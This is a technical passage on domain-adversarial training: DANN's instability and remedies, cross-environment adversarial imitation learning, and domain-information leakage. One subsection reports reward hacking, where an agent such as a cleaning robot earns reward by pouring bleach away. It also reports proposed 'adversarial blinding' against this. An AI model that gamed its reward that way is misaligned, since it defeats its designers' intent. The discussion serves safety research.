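λ_p = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. The learning rate fell at the same time, as μ_p = 0.01/(1 + 10p)^0.75. The product of the two sets the size of the adversarial step.

| p | λ | Learning rate | Product |
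|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.0059 | 0.0027 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

The adversarial step is thus largest about a fifth of the way through training, and then shrinks even though λ keeps rising. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the number 10 in the schedule for λ. They applied the schedule only to the feature extractor and trained the domain classifier with λ fixed at 1. Their general formula also multiplies the domain classifier's update by λ, so under this schedule the classifier would not learn at the start, when it most needs training.

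### The original experiments

The simplest test used points in a plane. The source was two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, and the target was a similar unlabeled set rotated by 35 degrees. The comparison network had 15 hidden units, like DANN, and also trained a domain classifier, but the domain gradient did not reach its hidden layer. Both networks classified the source correctly, but only DANN also classified every target point correctly. In the comparison network, most hidden units roughly captured the rotation, and adversarial training removed the most prominent of these patterns.

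The effect was much smaller on real text. The task was to predict from an Amazon review's words whether the customer had given at least four stars. With four product categories (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances), there are twelve ways to train on one category and test on another. Each transfer used 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. In the joint paper, DANN's accuracy averaged 0.763 over the twelve transfers, compared with 0.761 for the same network without the adversary. DANN was ahead in nine transfers, behind in two and level in one. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was better, which the paper describes as significant, though it falls short of the usual 0.95.

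The gap widened to about one percentage point, 0.813 against 0.803, when both networks received features from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. A linear classifier could tell the product categories apart more easily from these features than from the raw word counts, yet the features transferred better. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory. Adding DANN made the categories harder to distinguish and raised the average accuracy, so invariance may still have helped, but it can't explain why the autoencoder features transferred better than the word counts.

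Ajakan and colleagues chose their settings using 100 labelled target reviews, which would not be available if the target were truly unlabelled. The joint paper instead used *reverse validation*. This method trains a classifier on the source, uses it to label target reviews, trains a second classifier on those predicted labels, and tests the second one on held-out source reviews with known labels.

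The method became well known for its results on images. In the table, MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M contains the same digits blended into colour photographs, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. The third column gives the accuracy of a network trained with target labels, which is a rough upper limit.

| Source and target | Source only | DANN | Target labels | Share of gap closed |
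|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

The reverse of the third transfer, from MNIST to SVHN, failed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% with or without the adversary. The features of a network trained on MNIST separated the two datasets strongly, while those of a network trained on SVHN mixed them much more, and the authors think this explains the difference between the two directions. In the earlier version of the work, Ganin and Lempitsky reported 81.5% for DANN on MNIST-M, nearly five points above the later figure, and 74.0% for the unadapted traffic-sign network, compared with 79.0% in the later version. Neither paper gives a margin of error for these four transfers.

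On Office-31, the researchers started from a network pretrained on a large image collection. DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% when the source was product pictures from Amazon and the target was webcam images. Accuracy between the webcam and a digital SLR camera was already high, and it rose from 96.1% to 96.4% in one direction and from 97.8% to 99.2% in the other. Late in training, target accuracy fell slightly while source accuracy still improved. Without the domain classifier, target accuracy fell much more.

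The method also worked beyond classification. To recognise the same pedestrian in different camera views, the researchers replaced the label predictor with a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images of the same person. Domain-adversarial training improved matching on all eight pairs of datasets, most clearly where the two datasets differed most.

### Why training can be unstable

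DANN can also do worse than a network trained on the source alone, an outcome known as *negative transfer*. *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) attributes this risk to the method's sensitivity to the schedule for λ and to the relative capacities of the domain classifier and the feature extractor. The updates are another cause. In ordinary training, a small enough step always lowers the loss, but a DANN has no single quantity that all three updates lower.

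A model with two numbers shows what can happen. Let g be the average difference between the features of the two hospitals, and u the weight that the domain classifier gives to the feature. Near the point where both are zero, the domain loss falls in proportion to the product ug. With a step size η that absorbs the constants, the updates are

u ← u + ηg and g ← g − ηu

If hospital A has the higher features, g is positive and u rises, which pushes g down. When g reaches zero, u is still positive, so g overshoots and becomes negative. Then u falls and changes sign too, and the cycle repeats. With infinitely small steps the pair would circle the balance point forever, but with finite steps it spirals outwards, because each update multiplies its distance from that point by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps.

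Real networks also have forces that pull them towards balance, so the outcome depends on whether these outweigh the rotation. In *Domain Adversarial Training*, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) analyse this case as a game with three players, one for each network. They define a solution as a *local Nash equilibrium*, a point where no network can lower its loss by slightly changing only its own weights. At such a point, the feature extractor and the label predictor might still improve by changing together.

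Near such a point, the motion splits into components with eigenvalues a + ib, where a is negative and measures how fast the component decays, and b measures how fast it rotates. Where rotation is faster than decay, gradient descent converges only if

η < −2a/(b² − a²)

In Acuna and colleagues' worked example, a is −3 and b is about 99. Their formula limits the learning rate to about 0.0006, although the paper prints a value ten times higher. Training a network for classification alone involves no rotation, because the matrix of second derivatives of a single loss is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues.

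### Changing the loss for the features

The reversed domain loss also gives the feature extractor only a weak gradient when the domain classifier is confident and correct. For a single image, let q be the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct environment. The reversed gradient lowers the log-odds of that environment with magnitude 1 − q. Early in training on very different environments, q is close to 1, so the gradient almost vanishes.

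Ganin and Lempitsky describe an alternative, taken from generative adversarial networks, in which the feature extractor minimises the domain loss with the domain labels swapped. This gives a push of q. Eric Tzeng and colleagues proposed a *confusion loss*, which is lowest when the domain classifier gives every environment the same probability. With two environments, its push is q − ½.

| Probability of the correct environment, q | Reversed gradient | Swapped labels | Confusion loss |
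|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

The gradient of the confusion loss is zero when the domain classifier outputs one half and changes direction beyond it, so training doesn't push one hospital's features past that point towards the other's. The reversed gradient keeps pushing and is strongest for images that the domain classifier already gets wrong. In theory, swapping the domain labels helps most at the start of training, but Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement when they tried it.

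ADDA (adversarial discriminative domain adaptation), another method by Tzeng and colleagues, also changes the architecture. It trains a feature extractor and a label predictor on the source, freezes them, and then trains a separate feature extractor for the target using swapped domain labels. Keeping the source features fixed makes the adversarial training simpler. However, the target images have no task labels, so nothing in the second stage prevents the features of diseased patients at hospital B from matching those of healthy patients at hospital A.

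Some practitioners limit the size of the gradient. Jung and Kim (2020), in *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, trained a speech synthesiser to keep its text features from revealing which of 1,151 speakers read the sentence. They clipped gradients larger than 0.1, citing earlier work in which outliers made training with the reversal layer unstable. Listeners' ratings of naturalness rose from 2.17 to 3.04 with adversarial training, but there were only six listeners, and no experiment tested the effect of clipping by itself.

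### Changing the optimiser

Gradient descent follows a straight line from the current point, and on a circular path a straight line always leads outwards. Acuna and colleagues therefore replaced it with methods for solving differential equations. The simplest, a second-order Runge–Kutta method, takes a trial step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and moves by the average of the two:

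w ← w − (η/2) [v(w) + v(w − ηv(w))]

Here w contains the weights of all three networks, and v(w) contains their gradients, with the sign reversal included. In the two-number model at η = 0.1, this reduces the outward drift per step from 0.5% to about 0.001%. In the example with a = −3, it raises the largest usable learning rate more than tenfold, from about 0.0006 to about 0.007.

They tested the method on VisDA-2017, which has rendered 3D models as its source and photographs as its target. DANN's accuracy rose from 71.7% with a carefully tuned standard optimiser to 73.8% with the new one. The new runs also used a higher learning rate and a different batch size, so the gain does not come from the update rule alone, although tolerance of higher learning rates is the advantage the theory predicts. With a more recent adversarial method, the standard optimiser reached 72.9% after 29,500 steps,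 and the new one reached 76.4% after 10,500. Each new step needs two gradient computations, so the new optimiser saves about 30% of the computation while taking 64% fewer steps.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) analyzes convergence theoretically and lists domain adaptation among its examples of such games. Its analysis relies on a *hidden convex–concave* structure, meaning that the objective is convex–concave as a function of the networks' outputs, though not of their weights. This structure exists only under certain conditions on the networks and the loss.

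### Smoothing the task loss

A classifier often works better on new data if training ends in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. In *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) asked whether this also holds for domain-adversarial training, and found that it depends on which loss is flat. They used *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then updates the original weights with the gradient computed there.

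The smoothing test used CDAN, a version of DANN that also gives the domain classifier information about the predicted class. On a transfer from artistic images to clip art, accuracy was 54.3% without smoothing. Smoothing only the task loss raised it to 55.7%, smoothing only the domain loss lowered it to 51.0%, and smoothing both gave 54.9%. The smoothed domain classifier was worse at identifying the environment, so it gave the feature extractor a poorer estimate of the difference to remove. For DANN, smoothing the task loss added about one percentage point on average over four transfers with a convolutional network, and 3.3 points with a vision transformer. The size of the short move used in smoothing needs tuning for each dataset.

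Rangwani and colleagues also found that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, ended in sharper regions than plain stochastic gradient descent and made more errors on the target. In the digit experiments by Acuna and colleagues, Adam was the least stable of the usual optimisers and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. Jung and Kim, however, used Adam. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* (2025), which predicts deaths from cancer, used the related AdamW with a fixed λ and credits AdamW with helping to stabilise training.

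Details of the domain classifier can matter more than any of these remedies. Rangwani and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 68.4% for CDAN without smoothing on the twelve Office-Home transfers, compared with 63.8% in the paper that introduced it. They attribute the whole difference to batch normalisation in the domain classifier, which rescales features using their average and spread within each batch. Smoothing the task loss added another 1.1 points.

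## Imitation learning across different environments

In *imitation learning*, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert. The expert and the learner, or *novice*, often act in different environments. A robot might learn from videos of a person in another room, or a simulated arm might learn from recordings of a longer arm filmed at another angle. Stadie and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to this problem. Their method uses a classifier's output as the novice's reward, so a classifier that relies on a spurious feature can leave the novice without a useful reward.

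### A classifier as the source of reward

A novice acts according to a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy so that the novice collects as much *reward* as possible, where the reward is a number received after each step. For many tasks, it is hard to write down a formula for the reward. *Behavioural cloning* doesn't need one, because it trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. However, it requires a record of the expert's actions, and a video of a person doesn't contain the motor commands a robot would need.

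*Adversarial imitation* gets the reward from a classifier instead. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced it in 2016 under the name generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the novice's, and the novice earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. Let d(o) be the probability that the discriminator assigns to "novice" for an observation o. In the version that uses observations alone, the contest is

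minimise over the discriminator, maximise over the policy: −E_novice[ln d(o)] − E_expert[ln(1 − d(o))]

and the reward for an observation is −ln d(o). An observation with d = 0.9 earns 0.11, one with d = 0.5 earns 0.69, and one with d = 0.1 earns 2.30. If the novice comes to behave exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than assign one half to everything.

The expression is a sum of cross-entropies, so the earlier argument about domain classifiers also applies. The discriminator estimates the mutual information between the observation and the label "expert" or "novice", and the policy is trained to lower it.

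The policy can succeed only if its actions affect the features that the discriminator uses. Suppose the novice must move an arm to a target that is blue in the expert's recordings and red in the novice's environment. The discriminator can identify every image of the novice by colour alone. It might then assign d = 0.99 to all of them, and the novice would receive a reward of 0.01 whether or not the arm reached the target.

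Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that this problem may be less severe for networks that generate images, because such a network controls every pixel and could repaint the target. They also tested the extreme case on a simulated robot arm, giving every image of the expert a fixed reward of 1 and every image of the novice a fixed reward of 0. On a block-lifting task, the novice collected about half as much true reward as with their best method. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, it made no progress. The novice probably had partial success on the first task because the learning algorithm also used the expert's recordings as examples of rewarded behaviour.

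### Third-person imitation learning

Stadie and colleagues call the problem *third-person imitation learning* because the novice observes the expert from outside. Their discriminator consists of a feature extractor, which produces features Z, and a label predictor, which uses Z to predict the task label Y ("expert" or "novice"). The domain label D indicates whether an image shows the expert's or the novice's environment. They require I(Z;D) = 0 and enforce it approximately with a domain classifier and a gradient reversal layer.

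This constraint can't work if the only recordings are of the expert and the novice. All the expert's images would come from one environment and all the novice's from the other, so Y and D would be the same variable. Features with no information about the environment would then have none about the behaviour. Stadie and colleagues therefore add recordings of a non-expert in the expert's environment.

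| Recording | Environment (D) | Behaviour label (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert's | Expert |
| Non-expert | Expert's | Novice |
| Novice's own attempts | Novice's | Novice |

The first two kinds of recording have the same scenery, so the discriminator can separate them only by the behaviour.

The extra recordings weaken the link between behaviour and environment but do not remove it, because no recording shows expert behaviour in the novice's environment, which is what the training is meant to produce. With 100 recordings of each kind, the mutual information between Y and D falls from 1 bit to 0.25 bits.

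Because of the remaining link, the constraint conflicts with the task for part of training. Suppose the expert always succeeds, the non-expert never does, and the features record only whether an attempt succeeded. While the novice always fails, this feature carries 0.25 bits about the environment. That falls to zero when the novice succeeds half the time, then rises back to 0.25 bits as the novice approaches perfect success. Adversarial training against a domain classifier therefore penalizes the feature the reward needs, both early and late in training. The feature can survive under a moderate λ but not under a strict constraint.

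Each round of training combines stored recordings from the expert's environment with new attempts by the novice. Gradient descent updates the feature extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier. The novice then makes further attempts, and the discriminator scores them. Trust region policy optimisation uses these scores to update the policy, limiting how far it can change in one update.

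A single image often doesn't show whether the behaviour is good. An arm far from its target may be following a bad policy or may have started in an unlucky position. The label predictor therefore receives the features of two images taken four time steps apart, but the domain classifier receives the features of only one, so the constraint covers single images and not pairs. Two sets of features can each be independent of the environment and still identify it together, like the two binary features that agree at one hospital and differ at the other. If the environments differed only in how fast things move, the domain classifier couldn't detect the difference, but the label predictor could use it.

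### Three simulated tasks

Stadie and colleagues tested the method in a physics simulator.

| Task | Aim | Differences between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Move a point to a target in a plane | Camera angle, target colour |
| Reacher | Touch a target with a two-jointed arm | Camera angle, arm length, target colour |
| Inverted pendulum | Balance a pole | Pole colour |

The camera angles differed by about 40 degrees. In Reacher, the new angle also changed the background from mostly grey to roughly 30% black. Across five runs, the novice learned a reasonable policy in all three tasks. Training was unstable at first, while the domain classifier disrupted the learned reward, but then settled. The novice did somewhat worse than the upper limit, a novice trained by ordinary GAIL on recordings from its own viewpoint. A policy trained on first-person recordings and then used unchanged in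 the other environment failed badly.

An ablation removed the domain classifier, the second image, or both. Removing both leaves a method very close to GAIL. The domain classifier was essential for good performance in all three tasks, while the second image helped only slightly. The best amount of time between the two images also varied by task. If it is too short, the novice's actions have hardly changed the scene, and if it is too long, the link between action and result is hard to detect.

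When the invariance weight λ was too low, learning was slower and the features still identified the environment. When it was too high, training destroyed information so quickly that the discriminator could no longer learn an accurate reward. The table of weights for the lung sign and the scanner shows the same two failures, but here they harm the policy.

In the point task, the final reward fell roughly in proportion to the angle between the two cameras, but the Reacher results followed no such clear pattern.

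In the pendulum task, the environments differed only in colour because the method failed when the camera angle changed. Stadie and colleagues explain that without a target point, the domain-invariant features held too little information. This is plausible because in the other two tasks, the features can record how far the arm or point is from its target, and a distance of zero looks the same from any angle. A pendulum has no such reference point, and its tilt in the image depends on both the pole and the camera, so features that record the tilt also carry information about the camera.

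### Limits above zero

Cetin and Celiktutan call their method *DisentanGAIL* (disentangling generative adversarial imitation learning). It limits mutual information, which it estimates with MINE, instead of constraining it to zero. In their toy example, one bit records the environment and another records whether the agent has reached its goal. A limit of zero would erase the goal bit.

| | Expert's environment | Novice's environment | Total |
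|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Goal not reached | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The two environments are equally common, so H(D) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty about the environment is 0.722 bits for the observations at the goal and 0.863 bits for the others. Therefore

I(goal;D) = 1 − (5/12 × 0.722 + 7/12 × 0.863) = 0.196 bits

In these recordings, the environment and the behaviour label coincide again, so the more a feature reveals about the environment, the more it helps the discriminator. The novice, however, needs a feature whose reward depends on the novice's actions. The next table compares four possible features, using the discriminator's probability of "expert" as the reward. It covers the 12 observations and also *task-free* recordings, in which neither agent tries to do the task and random movement is assumed to reach the goal in 10% of observations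 in either environment.

| Feature | Information in the 12 observations (bits) | Information in task-free recordings (bits) | Novice's reward at the goal | Novice's reward elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Goal reached | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Goal reached in the expert's environment | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Environment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the feature "goal reached" gives the novice a reason to move towards the goal. Cetin and Celiktutan's limit of 0.99 bits on the expert's and novice's attempts rules out the environment digit but allows "goal reached in the expert's environment". The discriminator would use that feature instead of "goal reached", since it carries more than twice the information, but the novice would then get the same reward everywhere. Their second limit, 0.001 bits on the task-free recordings, rules this feature out, but only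 if the random movement in those recordings sometimes reaches the goal. Otherwise the feature would always be zero there and would satisfy the limit.

The first limit is very loose. If errors are equally common in both directions, 0.99 bits of information allows a discriminator to identify the environment correctly 99.9% of the time. The units may make it looser still. Cetin and Celiktutan give the limits in bits, but their equations for the estimate use powers of e, so the result is in nats. The information about two equally common environments can't exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. It is unclear from the equations alone which unit the experiments used, but if they followed the equations as printed, a limit of 0.99, or even the tighter 0.75, could take effect only when MINE overestimated the information. The limit on the task-free recordings would then account for most of the method's benefit.

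DisentanGAIL enforces its limits with the adaptive rules for λ described earlier. In imitation learning, these rules have a further advantage over a fixed weight. The novice's recordings change as it improves, so a weight that holds the information at its limit early in training may be too high or too low later.

### Disguised domain information

The feature extractor can lower MINE's estimate without discarding any information by encoding the environment in a form that the statistics network can't yet detect. Cetin and Celiktutan call this *domain information disguising*. The same can happen with a domain classifier.

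They train two statistics networks from different starting weights and use the larger of the two estimates, so that information about the environment goes undetected only if both networks miss it. They also apply *spectral normalisation* to the discriminator, rescaling each layer's weights to limit how much the output can change in response to a small change in the features. If the feature extractor encodes the environment in tiny differences between features, the discriminator then can't make much use of them. Neither method guarantees that the information is gone. The two statistics networks have the same design, so they may both miss the same pattern, and the normalised discriminator can still use any large difference in the features.

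### How DisentanGAIL performed

Cetin and Celiktutan compared their constraints with a *domain-confusion loss*, the kind of penalty used in third-person imitation learning, and with no regularisation. The table gives results for two of their tasks. In this version of Reacher, the environments differed in appearance and in the agent's body. In Striker, a jointed arm must hit a ball into a goal. The scores again run from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (the expert).

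| Task | DisentanGAIL | Domain-confusion loss | No regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, both differences | 0.860 | 0.523 | 0.186 |
| Striker | 0.921 | 0.554 | 0.504 |

The domain-confusion loss improved performance over no regularisation by a large amount in Reacher and a small amount in Striker. DisentanGAIL performed far better than either in both environments, by margins much larger than the differences from tightening its first limit. Each figure is the average, over five runs, of the best performance each run had reached so far. This score never falls, so it doesn't show whether a novice later lost what it had learned. That matters for adversarial methods because they are prone to instability, though all three methods were scored the same way.

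### Spurious features within one environment

A discriminator can rely on spurious features even when the expert and the novice share an environment. Żołna and colleagues studied this with simulated robot arms that learned to lift, stack and insert objects from 100 human demonstrations per task. Early in training, the novice behaves so differently from the expert that the discriminator can tell them apart by behaviour alone. As the novice improves, this difference shrinks and the discriminator increasingly relies on incidental differences, such as the objects' initial positions. The reward therefore becomes less informative as the novice begins to succeed.

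*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a related risk. When the novice's actions affect the spurious features, its policy may settle into situations that match the expert's recordings in those features but involve no meaningful behaviour. The reward is then misleading as well as uninformative.

Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), uses two *constraining sets*, one of expert images and one of novice images, chosen so that only spurious features distinguish them. By default, these are the first 10 images of each episode, before much task behaviour has occurred. Images of random behaviour worked about equally well. The discriminator trains on the full recordings as usual. Whenever it correctly classifies at least half of the images in a balanced sample from the constraining sets, training also reverses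 its loss on those images so that it unlearns whatever separates them.

Like DisentanGAIL's limit on task-free recordings, TRAIL's constraint uses images without task behaviour to isolate the spurious differences, which nobody has to list in advance. DisentanGAIL limits the information in the features, whereas TRAIL constrains the discriminator's outputs, so TRAIL's features may still contain the spurious information as long as it doesn't help the discriminator on the constraining sets.

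The main comparison was with GAIL plus *early stopping*, which ends an episode when the discriminator's score suggests that the novice is succeeding, so that images of success remain more common in the expert's recordings than in the novice's. The rewards below are the best in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over runs, out of a maximum of 200.

| Task | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
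|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift a block with two irrelevant blocks present | about 30 | about 180 |

The ordinary discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. It classified 25 new expert demonstrations as the novice's, while TRAIL's discriminator gave new and old demonstrations similar scores. The researchers confirmed the cause by starting the novice's training episodes from the expert's block positions, so that the positions no longer identified the expert. GAIL with early stopping then did much better.

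TRAIL also needed *data augmentation*, which randomly crops the training images, changes their brightness or adds noise. Without it, TRAIL's reward with the irrelevant blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. The constraining sets were therefore necessary but not sufficient for success on this task.

In another test, the researchers changed the colour of the expert's gripper to imitate how wear changes a real robot's appearance. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting the block, while TRAIL did better than the expert. Żołna and colleagues also report that gradient reversal, as in third-person imitation learning, did not adequately prevent spurious associations in their setting. This may be partly because there was no separate domain label. When everything happens in one environment, only the behaviour label distinguishes the expert's images from the novice's.

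### Later approaches to cross-environment imitation

Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, train the policy together with a mapping between the two domains. They use a mutual information criterion to find a representation of the expert's states that keeps what matters for the task and is invariant to the rest. Their method needs no additional demonstrations, whereas Stadie and colleagues' needs non-expert recordings and DisentanGAIL uses task-free ones. *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (2025) extracts features for the discriminator from individual video frames.

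*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) changes what the competing classifier receives. Its input is a pair (l, x), where l contains the features of an image and x is the true state of the agent and its surroundings when the camera took the image. The aim is to reduce the average of

KL( p_s(l|x) ‖ p_t(l|x) )

where p_s and p_t are the feature distributions in the source and target environments. The classifier's log-odds for a pair estimate

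ln [p_s(l, x) / p_t(l, x)] = ln [p_s(l|x) / p_t(l|x)] + ln [p_s(x) / p_t(x)]

The last term depends only on how often each state occurs in the two environments, so changing the features of the stored images can't affect it. Training can reduce only the first term, which measures how much the features for the same state differ between environments.

This avoids the conflict in Cetin and Celiktutan's toy example. If the state x includes whether the agent has reached its goal, the goal digit is the same in both environments for any given state, so the constraint doesn't require removing it. A digit that identifies the environment would still differ and would have to be removed. However, training requires the true state for the images from both environments, which is available from a simulator but not from ordinary video. The method also differs from adversarial imitation because it aligns the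 policy's own features rather than those of a discriminator that supplies the policy's reward.

Another approach does without a discriminator. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) presents XIPER, whose reward is the likelihood that a video prediction model assigns to the novice's observations. The paper criticises discriminator-based methods, including third-person imitation learning and DisentanGAIL, for unstable training and for *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of what it should imitate. It also objects that these methods use images only for the reward and give the policy exact measurements of the state, such as joint positions, whereas XIPER's policy learns from pixels. A change of environment could still affect a video model's predictions, so removing the discriminator does not by itself remove the domain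 gap.

### Hiding the reward mechanism from the agent

The methods above keep information about the environment out of the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) proposes using the same kind of constraint to keep information about the reward away from the agent. The paper discusses *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In one of its examples, the designers reward a cleaning robot for using cleaning supplies, because cleaning well normally uses more of them, but the robot could earn the same reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

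*Adversarial blinding* would use adversarial training to prevent an agent from having mutual information with some part of its environment, or to penalise it for having any. Blinding the agent to the mechanism that generates its reward would make that mechanism harder to exploit. The paper calls this "cross-validation for agents", by analogy with hiding part of the data from a model to test it. The paper lists the proposal among other preliminary ideas and reports no experiment on it.

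Blinding would be easiest if the reward mechanism were separate from the task, such as a sensor that the robot has no reason to touch. In many tasks the two overlap. A robot rewarded for removing visible dirt must detect the dirt to clean it, but its reward also depends on the dirt. A strict information constraint would then remove information the robot needs, like the goal digit in the toy example. An agent can also sometimes exploit a mechanism without understanding it. A robot that once poured bleach down the drain and received a high reward could learn to repeat the action, even if its features contained no information about how the reward was produced.

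## Domain information that the competing classifier misses

Even if a domain classifier finishes training with 50% accuracy on images from two equally common hospitals, the features may still identify the hospital. *Leakage* is information about the environment that a new classifier can recover from the features after training.

### What chance accuracy can mean

The intended explanation is that the features are independent of the environment, so that no classifier could do better than guess.

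Another possibility is that the domain classifier is too simple or poorly trained. Suppose Z is a single number, distributed as follows.

| Value of Z | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 1/8 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

Z takes odd values only at hospital A and even values only at hospital B, so it carries 1 bit of information about the hospital. Z averages 0 at both hospitals, so logistic regression does best by ignoring it and giving each hospital a probability of one half, as with the earlier pair of binary features. A network with one hidden layer can identify the hospital every time by checking whether Z is close to 1 or −1.

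The features may also change faster than the domain classifier can follow. In the two-number model of unstable training, the classifier's weight u lags a quarter of a cycle behind g, the difference between the hospitals' features. For half of each cycle, u has the wrong sign and the classifier does worse than chance. Its accuracy therefore averages about 50%, although the hospitals' features differ almost all the time. If the features stopped changing, u would soon take the right sign.

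### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much a domain classifier can miss. They trained networks on tweets while trying to remove information about the author's race, gender or age, which serves as the domain label here. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the other was whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels had been inferred from the author's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy on every label.

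The feature extractor was a recurrent network, and the domain classifier had one hidden layer and a gradient reversal layer. After 50 passes through the data in the emoji task, the domain classifier predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the feature extractor and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

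They also tried to strengthen the adversary. The table gives the accuracy of the new classifier in each case.

| Adversarial training | Race (emoji task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One domain classifier, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 8,000 hidden units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
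| Five domain classifiers | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Standard adversarial training removed more than half of the new classifier's advantage over guessing for race, but only about a sixth for gender. Using five domain classifiers with different starting weights helped in all three columns, but emoji accuracy fell to 63.8%, from 67.4% without an adversary. With ten, the model could not learn the task, and at λ = 5 the emoji classifier never did better than guessing. Enlarging the domain classifier sometimes gave worse results. When it had 5,000 hidden units, a new classifier predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, slightly higher than with no adversary.

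Leakage was harder to remove when the attribute was linked to the task, which is the case that motivates the method. Elazar and Goldberg built an unbalanced version of the emoji data in which one racial group wrote 80% of the tweets in one class and the other group wrote 80% of those in the other class. Standard adversarial training reduced the recovery of race from 73.5% to 60.6%. Every larger domain classifier was less effective, with recovery between 63.8% and 69.4%, while using five classifiers together reduced it to 58.6%.

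For two balanced classes, an accuracy of 56% guarantees only about 0.01 bits of information about the class. But the leakage was uneven, and the features predicted some tweet authors' race labels fairly reliably. When the researchers repeated the emoji experiment ten times, at least nine of the ten new classifiers agreed on the race label for 946 test tweets, and 776 of those labels were correct.

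The new classifier had the same design as the domain classifier, so the domain classifier's size can't explain the result by itself. New classifiers also recovered race from the tweets used to train the adversary, with 62.2% accuracy, so the problem wasn't limited to unseen tweets. Slow learning is a plausible explanation, but resetting the domain classifier at intervals, or training it for a while before it influenced the features, gave no further improvement. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words contributed, because training updates their features too seldom. The tweets that the new classifiers labelled consistently did contain rarer words than the tweets they disagreed on.

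### A test on frozen features

These results suggest a test that works for any method of removing domain information.

1. Freeze the feature extractor and compute features for images that played no part in its training.
2. Divide the images into three parts, keeping all images of one patient together.
3. On one part, train new classifiers of several sizes, from logistic regression to networks with several hidden layers, until they stop improving.
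4. Choose the best classifier on another part. On the last part, measure its accuracy and its bound H(D) − CE(q).
5. Repeat the test within each task class.

Each classifier gives a lower bound on I(Z;D), so adding more of them can only improve the evidence. A low result is hard to interpret without its margin of error. On 1,000 balanced test images, an accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. Repeating the test within each task class helps when disease is more common at hospital A, because a classifier could otherwise guess the hospital from the diagnosis alone. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by training and testing their new classifiers on balanced data, even when the original training data were unbalanced.

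Controls help show whether a classifier scores poorly because the features contain little domain information or because the classifier fails to find it. *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (2026) trained a classifier on particle collider data to recognise five domains from one part of a network's features. It scored 0.247, compared with 0.200, which is chance, when the domain labels were shuffled, and 1.0 when the true label was added to the features. The classifier could therefore find domain information when it was plainly present, and the features contained only a little. As the paper's title indicates, a drop in leakage still did not reliably predict a less biased final result.

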